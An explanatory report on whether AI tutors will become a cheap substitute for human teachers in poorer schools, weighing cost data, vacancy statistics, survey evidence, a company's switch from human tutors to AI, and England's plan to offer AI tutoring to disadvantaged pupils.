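# Will AI Tutors Become a Cheap Substitute for Human Teachers in Poorer Schools?

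## What does it mean to say AI tutors will replace teachers in poorer schools?

An AI tutor is software that teaches a pupil directly by setting work, giving feedback and answering questions. Programs that do some of this date back to the 1960s. Newer generative AI tutors, which run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT, do it in free conversation. Governments and schools have begun trying them out to give individual help to pupils whose families cannot pay for it. But some educators and commentators predict that schools short of money will use the software in place of adults, while affluent families keep paying for people to teach their children.

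Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, made the prediction in nearly its strongest form. Writing in the business magazine Fortune in October, he predicted that every child will soon have an AI tutor and only those whose parents can afford it will have a human teacher. He reasoned that teachers are scarce and expensive, while AI models of a given quality get much cheaper every year. He also thinks software is bad at making a child want to learn, which is the part of teaching that matters most to him. Korchevskyi has business interests on both sides of the question. He founded a network of schools in Ukraine and an IT education network in 26 countries, so he gains if parents believe that human teachers are worth having. According to his eLearning Industry profile, he also founded Sintegrum, whose AI platform handles hiring and staff training.

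The idea is older than ChatGPT. The teachers' magazine Tes reported in *Artificial intelligence ‘risks school apartheid’* (2018) that Rose Luckin, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education in London, had warned of an educational "apartheid" in which "bouncers and minders" would supervise poor pupils at their machines. A year later the journalist Nellie Bowles extended the argument beyond schools in a New York Times article, which the Australian broadcaster SBS republished as *Human contact is now a luxury good*. She argued that screens cut costs wherever they can be used, including in classrooms, so poorer people get more screens and richer people pay to avoid them. Her evidence about schools was mostly anecdotal, such as the popularity of a nearly screen-free Waldorf school in Silicon Valley. Her main example also fits the argument poorly. Bill Langlois, a lonely retired machine operator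 on a low income, spent his days talking to a cartoon cat on a tablet that a health programme had given him. He was delighted with the cat, which hadn't replaced anyone.

Trucano (2023) set out the logic most carefully in *AI and the next digital divide in education*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He described three digital divides. In the first, the rich have technology and the poor do not. In the second, both have it but only the rich have the skills to use it well. The third, which he marked with a question mark, would leave the rich with technology and people to help them use it, and the poor with technology only. He granted that this might sound far-fetched in 2023, when so many schools still lacked devices and a reliable connection. He took it seriously because during the pandemic, gaps in achievement between rich and poor pupils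 remained even in countries where most children had a device and internet access at home. Studies from places as different as Ghana and Poland also found that the involvement of parents and tutors often mattered. These findings are decent evidence that people matter when children learn from screens, but they are not evidence about whether schools will cut teachers.

By 2026, development banks and legislators were voicing this worry. The Inter-American Development Bank used the headline *Teachers and books for the rich, robots and screens for the poor?* (2026). The British government intends to offer AI tutoring tools to about 450,000 pupils on free school meals by the end of 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, *英國擬推 AI 輔導弱勢學童 專家樂觀中帶憂慮* (何, 2026). Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that the country must not end up with human teachers for rich children and chatbots for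 poor ones. Ministers answer that the tools should not replace teachers and will come with human oversight. Human tutors doubt the promise of oversight. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that their professional body asked to be consulted before the rollout.

### The opposite hope

Many people look at the same technology and expect it to make schooling more equal. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who built some of the first teaching programs, wrote in 1966 that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have what Alexander the Great had as a prince, "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Nobody disputed that individual tuition worked, Suppes argued in *The Uses of Computers in Education*; critics objected only to its cost, and the computer would deal with that. Sal Khan, the founder of the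 online learning charity Khan Academy, has made much the same promise for generative AI, and Bailey and Warner (2024), in *AI Tutors*, debated his book on the subject. (Korchevskyi notes that Khan conceded this year that most students were not using the tutor.)

People who hope for AI tutors and people who fear them both expect poorer children to get a great deal of AI tutoring. They disagree about what the children would have had otherwise, which depends heavily on where they live. The Brookings commentary describes a 2023 meeting of education ministers at which one minister was excited about AI because his country had classes of more than 60 pupils per teacher, teachers with little training, and children in no school at all. He did not expect to have enough qualified teachers in the near future. Chambers was talking about England, where a pupil on free school meals normally has a teacher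 already. An AI tutor that would be worse than the teaching pupils get in England could still be better than what many children in the minister's country have.

A third group worries that poorer children will be left without AI altogether. In February a commentator in Fortune (2026) named lack of funding as the biggest obstacle to closing an "AI divide" in American schools. If this group is right, AI tutors would not replace teachers in poorer schools, because those schools would not have the software.

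### What counts as an AI tutor

People often confuse three other kinds of software with AI tutors. The first, computer-assisted learning, is practice software with exercises and prewritten hints. In Suppes's first system, for example, each of eight classrooms had one teletype machine, and each pupil used it for five to ten minutes a day, usually on 20 exercises about something the teacher had already taught. A pupil who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and one who got less than 60% right moved down. The program followed its rules and could not answer pupils' questions.

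Suppes considered this the shallowest of three levels. The next was "tutorial" systems, which were meant to take main responsibility for teaching subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and to call a teacher over when a pupil had run through every explanation and was still stuck. The deepest level was dialogue, where a pupil could ask anything. In 1966 that existed only as crude prototypes, because it required a program to understand the meaning of a sentence. Generative AI tutors are roughly what he had in mind. The idea of software taking over from the classroom teacher therefore appears in the founding statement of the hope, decades before critics took it up as a fear, though Suppes expected the teacher to stay and have more time for individual pupils.

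General chatbots are the second source of confusion. A pupil can ask ChatGPT for an explanation, but has to start the exchange and can just as easily ask for the answer. One of Korchevskyi's main pieces of evidence is a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers about their use of chatbots. One in five of those from families earning under $30,000 a year said they did all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, against 7% of those from families earning $75,000 or more. The difference is striking, but it is about homework and doesn't show that schools are replacing teachers with software.

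Finally, some AI tools are designed for teachers or tutors rather than pupils. They draft practice questions, identify pupils who are struggling, or suggest what a tutor could ask next during a lesson. A school that buys them may end up with more human teaching.

The National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), a Stanford University group that studies tutoring, places tutoring models on a scale of "relational intensity" in *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026). The term means how deep and consistent the human connection between pupil and tutor is.

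| Model | Who leads the session | What the AI does | NSSA's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | A person, face to face or online | Nothing during the session | Strong, more so for face-to-face tutoring |
| Human tutor with AI support | A person | Helps the tutor behind the scenes | Early; may match or beat a tutor alone |
| AI tutor with human support | The software | Teaches, while an adult oversees and steps in | Early; results depend on how schools run it |
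| AI only | The software | Everything | Effectiveness unknown |

The top of the scale includes what this report calls intensive tutoring and American researchers call high-impact tutoring. The same trained person works with one to four pupils in frequent sessions, usually during the school day. NSSA argues that we can't assume an AI tutor will match the good results of intensive tutoring just because it works one-to-one.

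Thin evidence at the bottom of the scale is a reason for doubt but does not show harm. SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor*, a companion article, also accepts that more human contact does not always make a tool better. The scale covers only tutoring, so it leaves out the ordinary teacher with a class of 30 pupils, whom the prediction is mostly about.

### Five things "replace" could mean

A school can bring in an AI tutor and keep all its staff, yet its pupils can still end up with less teaching from them. There are five cases to distinguish, illustrated here with invented examples.

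1. A school cuts a teacher's post. It had three maths teachers, now has two, and sends the third teacher's classes to a computer room with an AI tutor and a supervisor.
2. A school never fills a vacancy. The physics teacher leaves, nobody suitable applies, and after a year of pupils following an AI course the school stops advertising.
3. Part of the lesson moves to software. A class still has its teacher and its five English lessons a week, but spends two of them on an AI tutor while the teacher catches up on marking.
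4. An education authority swaps a human tutoring programme for AI. It used to pay tutors to see struggling readers in groups of three, and now it buys licences.
5. A school adds AI and no adult time goes. Pupils keep every lesson and every tutor, and use the AI tutor for an hour in the evening.

Substitution means using software in place of adult teaching that pupils have, would otherwise have had, or are owed. The first four cases meet this definition, while the fifth is a supplement.

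The unfilled vacancy is the most contestable of these cases. If the school could not find a physics teacher at any salary it could pay, the software displaced nobody, as a defender of the school would point out. It still counts as replacement because the pupils were owed a physics teacher, and because a tolerable stopgap makes it easier to stop looking for one. But being owed a teacher doesn't affect how much pupils learn unless they would actually have got one, and in some poor countries far more pupils are owed a teacher than would get one.

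Suppose the teacher spends those two English lessons with small groups while everyone else works on the AI tutor. Each pupil gets fewer minutes with the teacher but much closer attention during them. The AI tutor still replaces the teacher for the rest of the time, though pupils might be better off overall.

The British government's assurance that AI will not replace *teachers* rules out the first of these cases but not the fourth, since a pupil on free school meals might otherwise have had a human tutor. Whether the plan replaces human tutoring or adds to it depends on what happens to the money for that tutoring.

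### Three claims

The prediction is really three claims, and evidence for one of them is often offered as if it supported all three.

1. Poorer schools will substitute AI tutors for adult teaching.
2. Affluent families will keep human attention for their own children.
3. Poorer pupils will lose by it.

If all three hold, schooling becomes stratified, with richer and poorer pupils sorted into different kinds of teaching that produce different results. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. Schools for the rich might also replace teachers with AI tutors, in which case teaching changes for everyone. Or poorer schools might replace teachers and their pupils might do better, because the teaching they had before was so bad.

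The second claim has a stronger and a weaker version. Bowles made the stronger one, that the rich would avoid screens. Trucano's third divide is only that the rich have people *as well as* technology. This is easier to believe and harder to disprove, since an affluent school full of AI tutors would still fit it as long as the teachers stayed.

The third claim is ambiguous too. "Lose" may mean that poorer pupils learn less than they would have without the AI tutor, or that they fall further behind richer pupils. Knowing how researchers measure learning helps explain how one can happen without the other.

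### Measuring gain and loss

Studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Human tutoring is among the most effective interventions researchers have tested. SCALE cites average effects of 0.29 to 0.37 SD, which would move the same pupil to about the 61st to 64th percentile.

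A hypothetical school, whose maths test has an SD of 10 marks, gives 100 pupils an AI tutor for one period a day. Sixty pupils use it and gain 5 marks over the year from that period. The other 40 never log on, and gain 1 mark from spending the period with a textbook. Forty is realistic, since 40% to 47% of pupils left to work alone never used the AI platform in trials that NSSA describes. The average gain over all 100 pupils is 3.4 marks.

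Whether that is good or bad depends on the counterfactual, which is what the pupils would have received without the technology.

| What the period would otherwise have been | Gain without the AI tutor | Effect of offering the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Private study, no teacher | 1 mark | +2.4 marks, or +0.24 SD |
| A weak teacher | 3 marks | +0.4 marks, or +0.04 SD |
| A good teacher | 6 marks | −2.6 marks, or −0.26 SD |

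The software and the pupils are the same in every row. Whether the pupils are worse off depends on what they would have had instead, which differs from row to row.

The figures in the last column are assignment effects (also called intention-to-treat effects), which are averages over everyone offered the programme, whether or not they used it. A company that counted only the 60 users could advertise a gain of 4 marks over private study, or 0.4 SD instead of 0.24 SD. That might overstate the programme's effect even on users, because pupils who choose to log on are probably keener than those who don't. The assignment effect is the relevant one for a head teacher deciding about a whole year group, because it includes the 40 pupils who never log on.

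Finally, suppose that the school in the first row is poor, and that an affluent school nearby buys the same AI tutor as a supplement. The affluent school's teachers make sure every pupil uses it, and its pupils gain the full 0.4 SD. The poorer pupils gain 0.24 SD but fall 0.16 SD further behind the affluent pupils.

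## Why might poorer schools replace adults with software?

Schools spend most of their money on people, so large savings are hard to find elsewhere. American public schools spent an average of $17,644 per pupil on running costs in 2023–24, and 76.8% of it went on pay and benefits, according to *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (Moore and Nelson, 2026), a release by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). That left about $4,100 per pupil for buses, heating, books, software and everything else. A school that had to cut its spending by 5% without cutting staff or their pay would have to cut everything else by more than a fifth.

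Pay for teachers and teaching assistants alone makes up 58% of spending on public schools on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *How are countries balancing teaching staff compensation with broader education investment?* (2025). The share is over 75% in Mexico and Portugal, and less than 45% in Finland, Estonia and Czechia.

Teaching also tends to become more expensive relative to other things. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, and economists now call the effect cost disease. A factory worker with better machines makes more each year, so the factory can raise wages without raising prices. But an hour's lesson for 30 children still takes an hour of a teacher's time, and the school has to raise pay roughly in line with other employers or its teachers will leave. The lesson therefore costs more. If wages rise 2% a year faster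 than prices, it costs almost 50% more in real terms after 20 years.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away*, a study of Khan Academy's AI tutor, that good tutoring is hard to make cheaper because it consists of a skilled adult attending to one child at a time. A language model, by contrast, can answer one more question for almost nothing.

A country as a whole can still afford teachers despite cost disease, because the productivity growth that pushes up their pay also makes the country richer. But cost disease hurts schools whose budgets grow more slowly than wages. A private school can raise its fees. In the United States, where local government supplies about 43% of school revenue, a district full of expensive houses can raise more tax than a poor one. State and federal grants make up much of the difference, but they depend on politicians renewing them.

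The end of federal pandemic aid may push poorer schools to replace adults with software. The aid provided $42.0 billion in 2023–24, or 4.0% of all school revenue, though the true percentage is probably higher because some states did not report their share. About half of what schools spent from it on running costs went on instruction. Districts had to spend the money by autumn 2024, as the North Carolina news site EdNC (2025) explained. Congress had distributed most of it using its formula for grants to schools with many poor pupils, so poorer districts had more to lose. In the Education Week article *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Langreo (2026) wrote that schools with uncertain funding might now turn to AI tutoring to cut costs.

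### Posts that schools cannot fill

Some schools can afford a teacher but can't find one. Nationally, though, the teacher shortage in the United States is fairly small. In October 2024, 3% of public school teaching posts were vacant, or about one in 33, and 35% of schools had at least one vacancy, according to NCES figures reported by K-12 Dive, an education news site.

Schools in poorer neighbourhoods are more likely to have vacancies. In October 2022, 57% of schools in high-poverty neighbourhoods had an empty teaching post, against 41% in low-poverty ones, according to NCES's *Forty-Five Percent of Public Schools Operating Without a Full Teaching Staff*. The following summer, hiring got slightly easier in richer neighbourhoods and harder in poorer ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *Teaching vacancies improved, but not at schools with higher shares of minority* reports that 77% of schools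 in richer neighbourhoods struggled to fill a post, against 86% in poorer ones. Schools in poor areas also filled fewer of their vacancies with fully certified teachers in 2024, at 72% against 79% nationally, according to an NCES release reposted by the blog Education Research Report (2024). In Pennsylvania, 38% of schools had a vacancy in 2024–25, and those with more poor pupils were worse off (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

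Florida's teachers' union counted 3,157 advertised teaching vacancies in August, hundreds more than a year before, according to WLRN's *Schools statewide and in South Florida face teacher and staff shortages* (2026). In Maryland, however, vacancies fell from 2,145 in 2022–23 to 572 this school year, a decline that the Maryland State Department of Education's *MSDE Announces Historic Declines in Teacher Vacancy Rate* attributes to higher pay and better recruitment.

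Schools that can't find teachers may also struggle to find tutors. NCES named tutors among the hardest non-teaching staff to recruit before the 2024–25 school year. A head teacher who wants to give struggling pupils more help may therefore have to use software because nobody applies for the tutoring job. Higher pay would attract more applicants. Substantial research supports paying teachers extra to work in high-poverty schools, which they leave at high rates, but few states do it. In *What if schools paid teachers more to work where they’re needed most?*, Barnum (2026) blamed tight budgets, competing priorities and teachers' unions.

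UNESCO and its partners estimated in October that the world needs 50 million additional teachers by 2030, 44 million in primary and secondary schools and 6 million in pre-primary, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). The world has 107 million teachers now, and 58% of the additional 50 million would replace people who leave, as 穆 (2026) reported for a Chinese education newspaper in *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*. That makes about 29 million replacements and 21 million extra teachers, so the workforce would have to grow by about a fifth.

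Sub-Saharan Africa needs 15 million of the 50 million teachers and Southern Asia needs 7.8 million, while Europe and North America together need nearly 5 million, according to Education International's *Education leaders call for urgent action to address global crisis* (2025). There is also too little money to train teachers or keep them, according to EdSurge's *The World's Classrooms Are Short 44 Million Teachers* (2025). An empty post in Pennsylvania normally has a salary attached, but the government of a country that is short of hundreds of thousands of teachers may have no money to pay a qualified applicant.

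### What $15 buys, and what $3,000 buys

Oreopoulos and Low put the price of Khan Academy with its AI tutor at about $15 per pupil per year. In their trial in Tennessee middle schools it raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as they would expect from Khan Academy's exercises without the AI. They put intensive tutoring at several thousand dollars per pupil for 0.2 to 0.4 SD. Taking 0.07 SD for the software, and $3,000 and 0.3 SD for the tutoring, gives:

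- software: $15 ÷ 0.07 = about $214 per SD
- tutoring: $3,000 ÷ 0.3 = $10,000 per SD

By this measure, tutoring costs 47 times as much for the same amount of learning. But a pupil with a tutor gains more than four times as much as a pupil with the software. The software would move a middle-ranked pupil only to about the 53rd percentile, while a tutor would move that pupil to about the 62nd.

Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils who are behind in maths, and must spend its budget on one or the other.

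| Budget | Average gain if all 1,000 get software | Pupils the district could tutor instead | Average gain over all 1,000 with tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.07 SD | 5 | 0.0015 SD |
| $150,000 | 0.07 SD, with $135,000 left over | 50 | 0.015 SD |
| $700,000 | 0.07 SD, with $685,000 left over | 233 | 0.07 SD |
| $3,000,000 | 0.07 SD, with $2,985,000 left over | 1,000 | 0.3 SD |

If a district has $15,000, software is clearly the better choice, because the money would buy it for all 1,000 pupils or tutoring for only five. Spending more on software after that adds no learning, since each pupil needs only one licence. The figure of $214 per SD therefore doesn't mean that $64 of software would give a pupil the 0.3 SD that a tutor provides. With a budget above $700,000, tutoring some of the pupils produces more total learning than giving all of them software. A sensible district would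 combine the two, and with $150,000 it could buy every pupil a licence and still tutor 45 of them. The cost-effectiveness figures support buying software first, but they are a poor argument for buying it instead of tutoring.

### Adding the adult back in

The $15 covers only the licence. Oreopoulos and Low reasonably counted nothing else, because the district was already running the remedial sessions in which pupils used the software. The district scheduled these daily for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight, led by a specialist or a classroom teacher. A school without such sessions would also have to pay for the adult, and perhaps for laptops and an internet connection.

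The study gives no wage, so the figures here are assumptions. A facilitator, an adult who supervises and motivates pupils but does not teach the subject, might cost $25 an hour including benefits. Half an hour a day for 180 days is 90 hours, which costs $2,250, or $375 for each of six pupils. With another $60 a year for a device and connection and $15 for the licence, the software costs $450 per pupil, or about $6,400 per SD. Including these costs makes tutoring 1.6 times as expensive per SD as the software, instead of 47 times.

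The answer depends heavily on who the adult is and how many pupils they supervise.

| Adult in the room | Cost per pupil | Cost per SD if the gain stays at 0.07 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted (licence only) | $15 | $214 |
| $25 an hour, 25 pupils | $165 | $2,357 |
| $25 an hour, 6 pupils | $450 | $6,429 |
| $50 an hour, 4 pupils | $1,200 | $17,143 |

When a well-paid specialist supervises a group of four, the software costs more per standard deviation of improvement than intensive tutoring. It would be much cheaper with one supervisor for 25 pupils, as long as they worked as hard as pupils do in a small group, which the trial did not test.

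These corrected figures are somewhat biased against the software. Pupils in the comparison group also had a daily session with an adult, so the 0.07 SD is a gain beyond whatever those sessions achieved. A school that started sessions from nothing would pay for the adult but would probably gain more than 0.07 SD. This trial can't show how much more, because it had no group of pupils without sessions.

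The licence is an extra cost for a school that already has the adult. The school saves money only if it assigns more pupils to each adult or removes the adult. Going from 6 pupils per facilitator to 25 saves $285 per pupil, 19 times the price of the licence. A school under pressure could be tempted by that saving, and could cite a trial as evidence that the software works even though the small groups in that trial kept their adult. Oreopoulos and Low deny that their results support replacing tutors or teachers, writing that "nothing in our results suggests that software closes that gap".

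In poor countries, wages are low but a laptop costs about as much as it does anywhere else. If the facilitator earned $1.50 an hour, removing them would save only $22.50 per pupil, and the device, connection and licence would still cost $75. Saving on wages is therefore a much weaker reason to use AI tutors there than in Tennessee, but poor countries still have a strong reason to try them because trained teachers are scarce.

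### What stands in the way

Schools look after children as well as teaching them. Working parents need somebody to be responsible for a ten-year-old until the afternoon, and an AI tutor can't break up a fight or notice that a child has come in without breakfast. This limits how many adults a school can do without, but it doesn't protect teachers' jobs, since cheaper supervisors such as Rose Luckin's "bouncers and minders" can do much of the looking after. In some places, though, the law requires a qualified teacher.

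Unions resist job losses and have members in most public schools. They may also make the shortage in poor schools harder to fix, if Barnum is right that they are part of the reason extra pay there is rare. Parents can protest, or move their child to another school if they can afford to, so a school with richer parents probably faces more pressure from them.

These protections are weaker for tutors and teaching assistants than for classroom teachers. The OECD cites a survey in which over half of secondary schools in the United Kingdom had recently cut support staff to save money. If a school replaces an adult with an AI tutor, the easiest person to replace first would be the one who takes small groups of struggling readers out of class. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026) recommends using AI to support human tutors rather than replace them, but notes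 that districts are buying the tools faster than evidence about them is becoming available.

### Not hiring instead of firing

It is easier for a school to leave a post empty when a teacher resigns than to dismiss a teacher, which means naming somebody, following a procedure and probably arguing with a union. Because nobody loses a job, the head can truthfully say that AI has replaced no member of staff.

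High-poverty schools have more chances to cut teaching jobs without dismissals because more of their teachers leave. For example, a poorer school with 50 teachers might lose eight a year and replace six. After five years it would have 40 teachers without having dismissed anyone. A richer school of the same size that lost two a year would have to stop hiring teachers for five years to shrink as much, and parents would notice that.

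This kind of cut can make staffing data look better. A school with 50 posts and 46 teachers has four vacancies. If it cuts the four empty posts and buys an AI course, it has no vacancies but still only 46 teachers. *School staff shortages in the news* (Bruno, 2026) shows that the problem is common. Several places that reported falling vacancies, including Maryland, had also cut posts or lost pupils, though one Maryland county reduced its vacancies without cuts or layoffs. In North Carolina, the superintendents' association attributed an earlier and larger fall to posts that schools cut when the pandemic money ran out. None of this is evidence that AI took over the work, but it does mean we can't tell from Maryland's fall to 572 vacancies alone how many more teachers pupils now have.

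National statistics don't settle the question either. Bruno explains in *School Staff Shortages and the Wider Labor Market* that the United States has no continuing national count of unfilled posts in public schools. The closest federal survey combines school districts with public colleges and counts every kind of employee. The number of teachers per pupil is a better guide than the number of vacancies, because eliminating an empty post reduces vacancies but leaves the number of teachers per pupil unchanged. But that ratio also rises when enrolment falls, and it doesn't change when a school keeps its teachers and gives part of their lessons to software.

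## Are poorer schools replacing adults with AI tutors now?

Poorer schools in the United States seem to be slightly behind richer ones in adopting AI. We would expect them to be ahead if tight budgets and unfilled posts were already pushing them towards AI tutors. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 143 private schools and 1,085 public schools, 87 of which were charter schools (publicly funded but independently run).

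Ninety per cent of principals said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, up from 6% three years earlier. But about 76% of schools had no licence or contract for an AI tutor, and 88% of principals said AI tools "never" or "very rarely" replaced whole-class teaching. Principals thought pupils used AI mostly for homework and writing, and teachers used it mostly for planning and paperwork.

To compare schools, Campos and Singleton built an index of AI integration, meaning how far a school has organised itself around AI instead of just letting people use it. The index has seven parts:

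- a written AI policy, with an extra point if it covers at least three of five topics, such as privacy and plagiarism
- encouragement for pupils to use AI, with clear rules
- teachers' use of AI by June of each year from 2022 to 2025
- the number of administrative tasks, out of four, for which the principal uses AI
- whether the principal expects extensive use of AI within three years
- a licence for an AI tutoring platform
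- staff training in AI

They put the seven parts on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result so that it had a standard deviation of 1.

Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored slightly lower on the index. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of disadvantage went with a score 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower, depending on whether disadvantage was measured by pupils' eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, their test scores or neighbourhood income. A school where 80% of pupils qualify for the lunches would score about 0.18 SD below one where 30% do, the difference between the 43rd and 50th percentiles. The gaps between types of school were larger, with charter schools scoring 0.23 to 0.33 SD below ordinary public schools and private schools 0.39 to 0.44 SD below them.

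A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a school has few AI tutors, because the tutoring licence is only one of the score's seven parts. Several of the others measure work that adults have done to make AI useful, such as writing rules and training staff, and poorer schools have done less of it. This is closer to Trucano's third divide, in which poorer pupils get technology without people to help them use it, than to schools replacing teachers with software.

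The survey also gives a reason to doubt that schools are now turning to AI to save money. Schools with at least $5,000 available for AI scored higher on the index, and so did the 13% that had spent pandemic aid on it. If schools were adopting AI mainly because they were short of money, we would expect the opposite. Spending per pupil made little difference, but the size of the school district accounted for about 36% of the gap between poorer and richer public schools. A small district has to do as much work to write a policy and run a training course for three or four schools as a large one does for dozens.

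In *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* (November 2026), Gonzalez, an English teacher at a high-poverty high school near Chicago, wrote that staff there reported little or no use of AI in their daily work. She worried that schools like hers lacked the tools and the training. She did not report that software was taking over anyone's job.

### What the survey would miss

None of this rules out replacement, because Campos and Singleton asked only how often AI, when a class uses it, replaces "direct whole-class instruction", not whether schools had cut posts or left them empty. A principal who had stopped paying a tutor to teach struggling readers in groups of three, and had bought AI licences instead, could truthfully answer "never". And 12% of principals said AI replaced whole-class instruction more often than "very rarely". The paper does not break those schools down by how poor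 their pupils are.

The response rate was also very low. Campos and Singleton invited 73,239 principals, and 1.7% replied. They handled this better than most survey researchers do, by offering randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment of $10 or $20. About 1.9% of those principals replied, compared with 1.3% of those offered no payment. The gaps between schools looked similar in each group, which suggests that keenness to answer did not create them. But this compares only the keenest 1.3% of principals with the keenest 1.9%, so we can't learn much from it about the other 98%.

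The survey is therefore decent evidence that AI had not taken over ordinary lessons in most American schools by last winter. It is weaker evidence about whether schools are using AI to replace human tutors or fill vacant jobs. Those changes would be the easiest for schools to make, and also the most difficult to detect.

### A company that replaced its tutors

The clearest documented case of replacement is at Third Space Learning, a British company that sells one-to-one maths tutoring to schools. For about a decade, human tutors, mostly graduates and undergraduates in India and Sri Lanka, taught its pupils online. Schools Week's *The companies launching AI tutors to 'transform the attainment gap'* reports that the company planned to replace them in 200 schools from September with Skye, an AI tutor that speaks with pupils. Korbey (2026), in *AI wants to teach the class*, confirms that the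 company moved almost all of its tutoring to AI in 2025.

Tom Hooper, the chief executive, argues that schools could never afford enough human tutoring for the pupils who needed it. One customer, Admirals Academy in Norfolk, used to spend about £3,000 a year on tutoring for around ten children. It now spends £5,000 a year on unlimited sessions for the whole school. Its deputy head called the cost savings "massive". The total bill has risen by two-thirds, but the cost per child, previously about £300, is lower as long as at least 17 children use Skye.

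Skye, the AI tutor, replaced a human tutor for about ten children and was an addition for all the others, who had no tutor before. Whether the school's pupils are better off overall depends on how much worse Skye is than a human tutor, if it is worse at all, and on how many of the other children use it enough to learn something.

Poorer pupils are probably overrepresented among those affected. Third Space Learning's *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap* (2026) reports that half of the pupils who use Skye are disadvantaged, well above their share of pupils in England. This is to be expected, because schools buy tutoring mainly for children who are behind, and poorer children are more likely to be behind. A general switch from human to AI tutoring in state schools would therefore affect poorer pupils most, even if nobody intended it to.

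Hooper would not tell Schools Week how many tutors had lost their work, but said they had been "very understanding and supportive". A reader who claimed to have taught more than 4,000 of the company's sessions disputed that in a comment on the article, saying there had been no meaningful consultation or advance notice. Nobody seems to have checked the comment. The tutors worked for a contractor and lived abroad, so no English school had to dismiss anyone, and the replacement would not appear in English figures on school staff.

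### Covering for missing teachers

Software is also filling in for classroom teachers in some schools, though the evidence is much weaker. George Greenbury, a former teacher who helped create an AI tutor called Inkling, told Korbey that some schools use it more widely "because otherwise their students would not have a teacher". Korbey writes that these schools had lost a teacher or were struggling to find a replacement. Using software to cover an unfilled vacancy is substitution as defined in the first section. Greenbury did not name the schools or say how many there were, and he has a product to promote. He believes pupils learn more in an hour with Inkling than they did in an hour of his own lessons.

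At The Leys, an expensive boarding school, pupils talk to the same tutor, Inkling, for only fifteen minutes a week during prep, the evening homework session, according to the Boarding Schools' Association's *The Leys Trials AI Inkling Tutor*. Inkling supplements teaching there but stands in for a teacher elsewhere. This fits the prediction that poorer schools will use AI tutors in place of teachers, but the evidence is two anecdotes, and we don't know that the schools without teachers are poor.

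Third Space Learning also advertises Skye for this purpose. Its *6 Ways Schools Are Using AI Tutoring To Reach More Pupils* suggests running AI maths sessions for any class "without their usual teacher", and its *Short-term maths cover whenever you need it* offers them for staff shortages as well as illness. The second page quotes a deputy head in Kent whose school was two maths teachers short. By his account, the school had hired long-term supply teachers and bought the software to address the gaps in learning he expected, so pupils still had an adult teaching them, though not a permanent one. Advertisements like these show that companies think there is demand for cover by software, but not how many schools have a class with no maths teacher at all.

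Software has replaced teaching most completely in schools for richer families. Alpha School, an American private chain where apps do all the academic teaching, charges between $10,000 and $65,000 a year, though its founders are working on a cheaper version.

### England's plan for 450,000 pupils

England matters more than any single company because its government intends to give AI tutors to poorer pupils nationally. In January 2026 the Department for Education announced, in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, that the tools would be available to schools by the end of 2027. The 450,000 figure is the number of pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16) whom the tools could support each year, not a forecast of how many will use them. In April the government invited companies to bid for the work in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build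 safe AI tutoring tools*. By then the tools were for Years 9 and 10 only, but the government still gave the figure as 450,000. It should be nearer 300,000 for two year groups instead of three.

The government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for English, maths, science and modern languages and test them in schools under teachers' supervision. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported six British winners in June, and the government now says there are eight. According to *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the contracts cover only research and development, and supplying AI tutors to schools would need a separate purchase. At the end of 2026, England has prototypes and classroom tests but does not yet have a national AI tutoring service that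 could replace anyone.

AI tutors may reach schools before there is good evidence on whether they work. DSIT concedes in its notice that there is limited evidence for the AI tutors already on the market. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported in September that another government-backed pilot had found most claims by education technology firms "impossible to substantiate". The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, is recruiting schools for three randomised trials of pupils' use of AI. But it plans to run them in spring and summer 2027, and at least two will test general-purpose tools from Google and Microsoft.

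The education researcher Ben Williamson thinks the programme has a more basic flaw. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises his argument that English policy moves from prototype to pilot to national standard as though the last step were already settled, with little room for the public to debate whether it wants AI tutors at all. The government has promised to make only "successful" tools available, but the value of that promise depends on whether ministers would cancel a popular programme because of a disappointing trial.

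### Would England's plan be substitution?

The government says poorer schools are not replacing adults with AI tutors. In January it promised that the tools would complement "high-quality face-to-face teaching", and ministers compare the pupils who will use them with richer classmates who have private tutors. On this view, poorer pupils who would otherwise have had only a teacher will now have an AI tutor as well.

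Critics point out that many of these pupils could have had a human tutor a few years ago. After the pandemic, the National Tutoring Programme subsidised tutors for disadvantaged pupils in English schools until 2024. Schools can still pay for tutors from their general budgets or the extra money they get for disadvantaged pupils, but they no longer have a fund set aside for tutoring.

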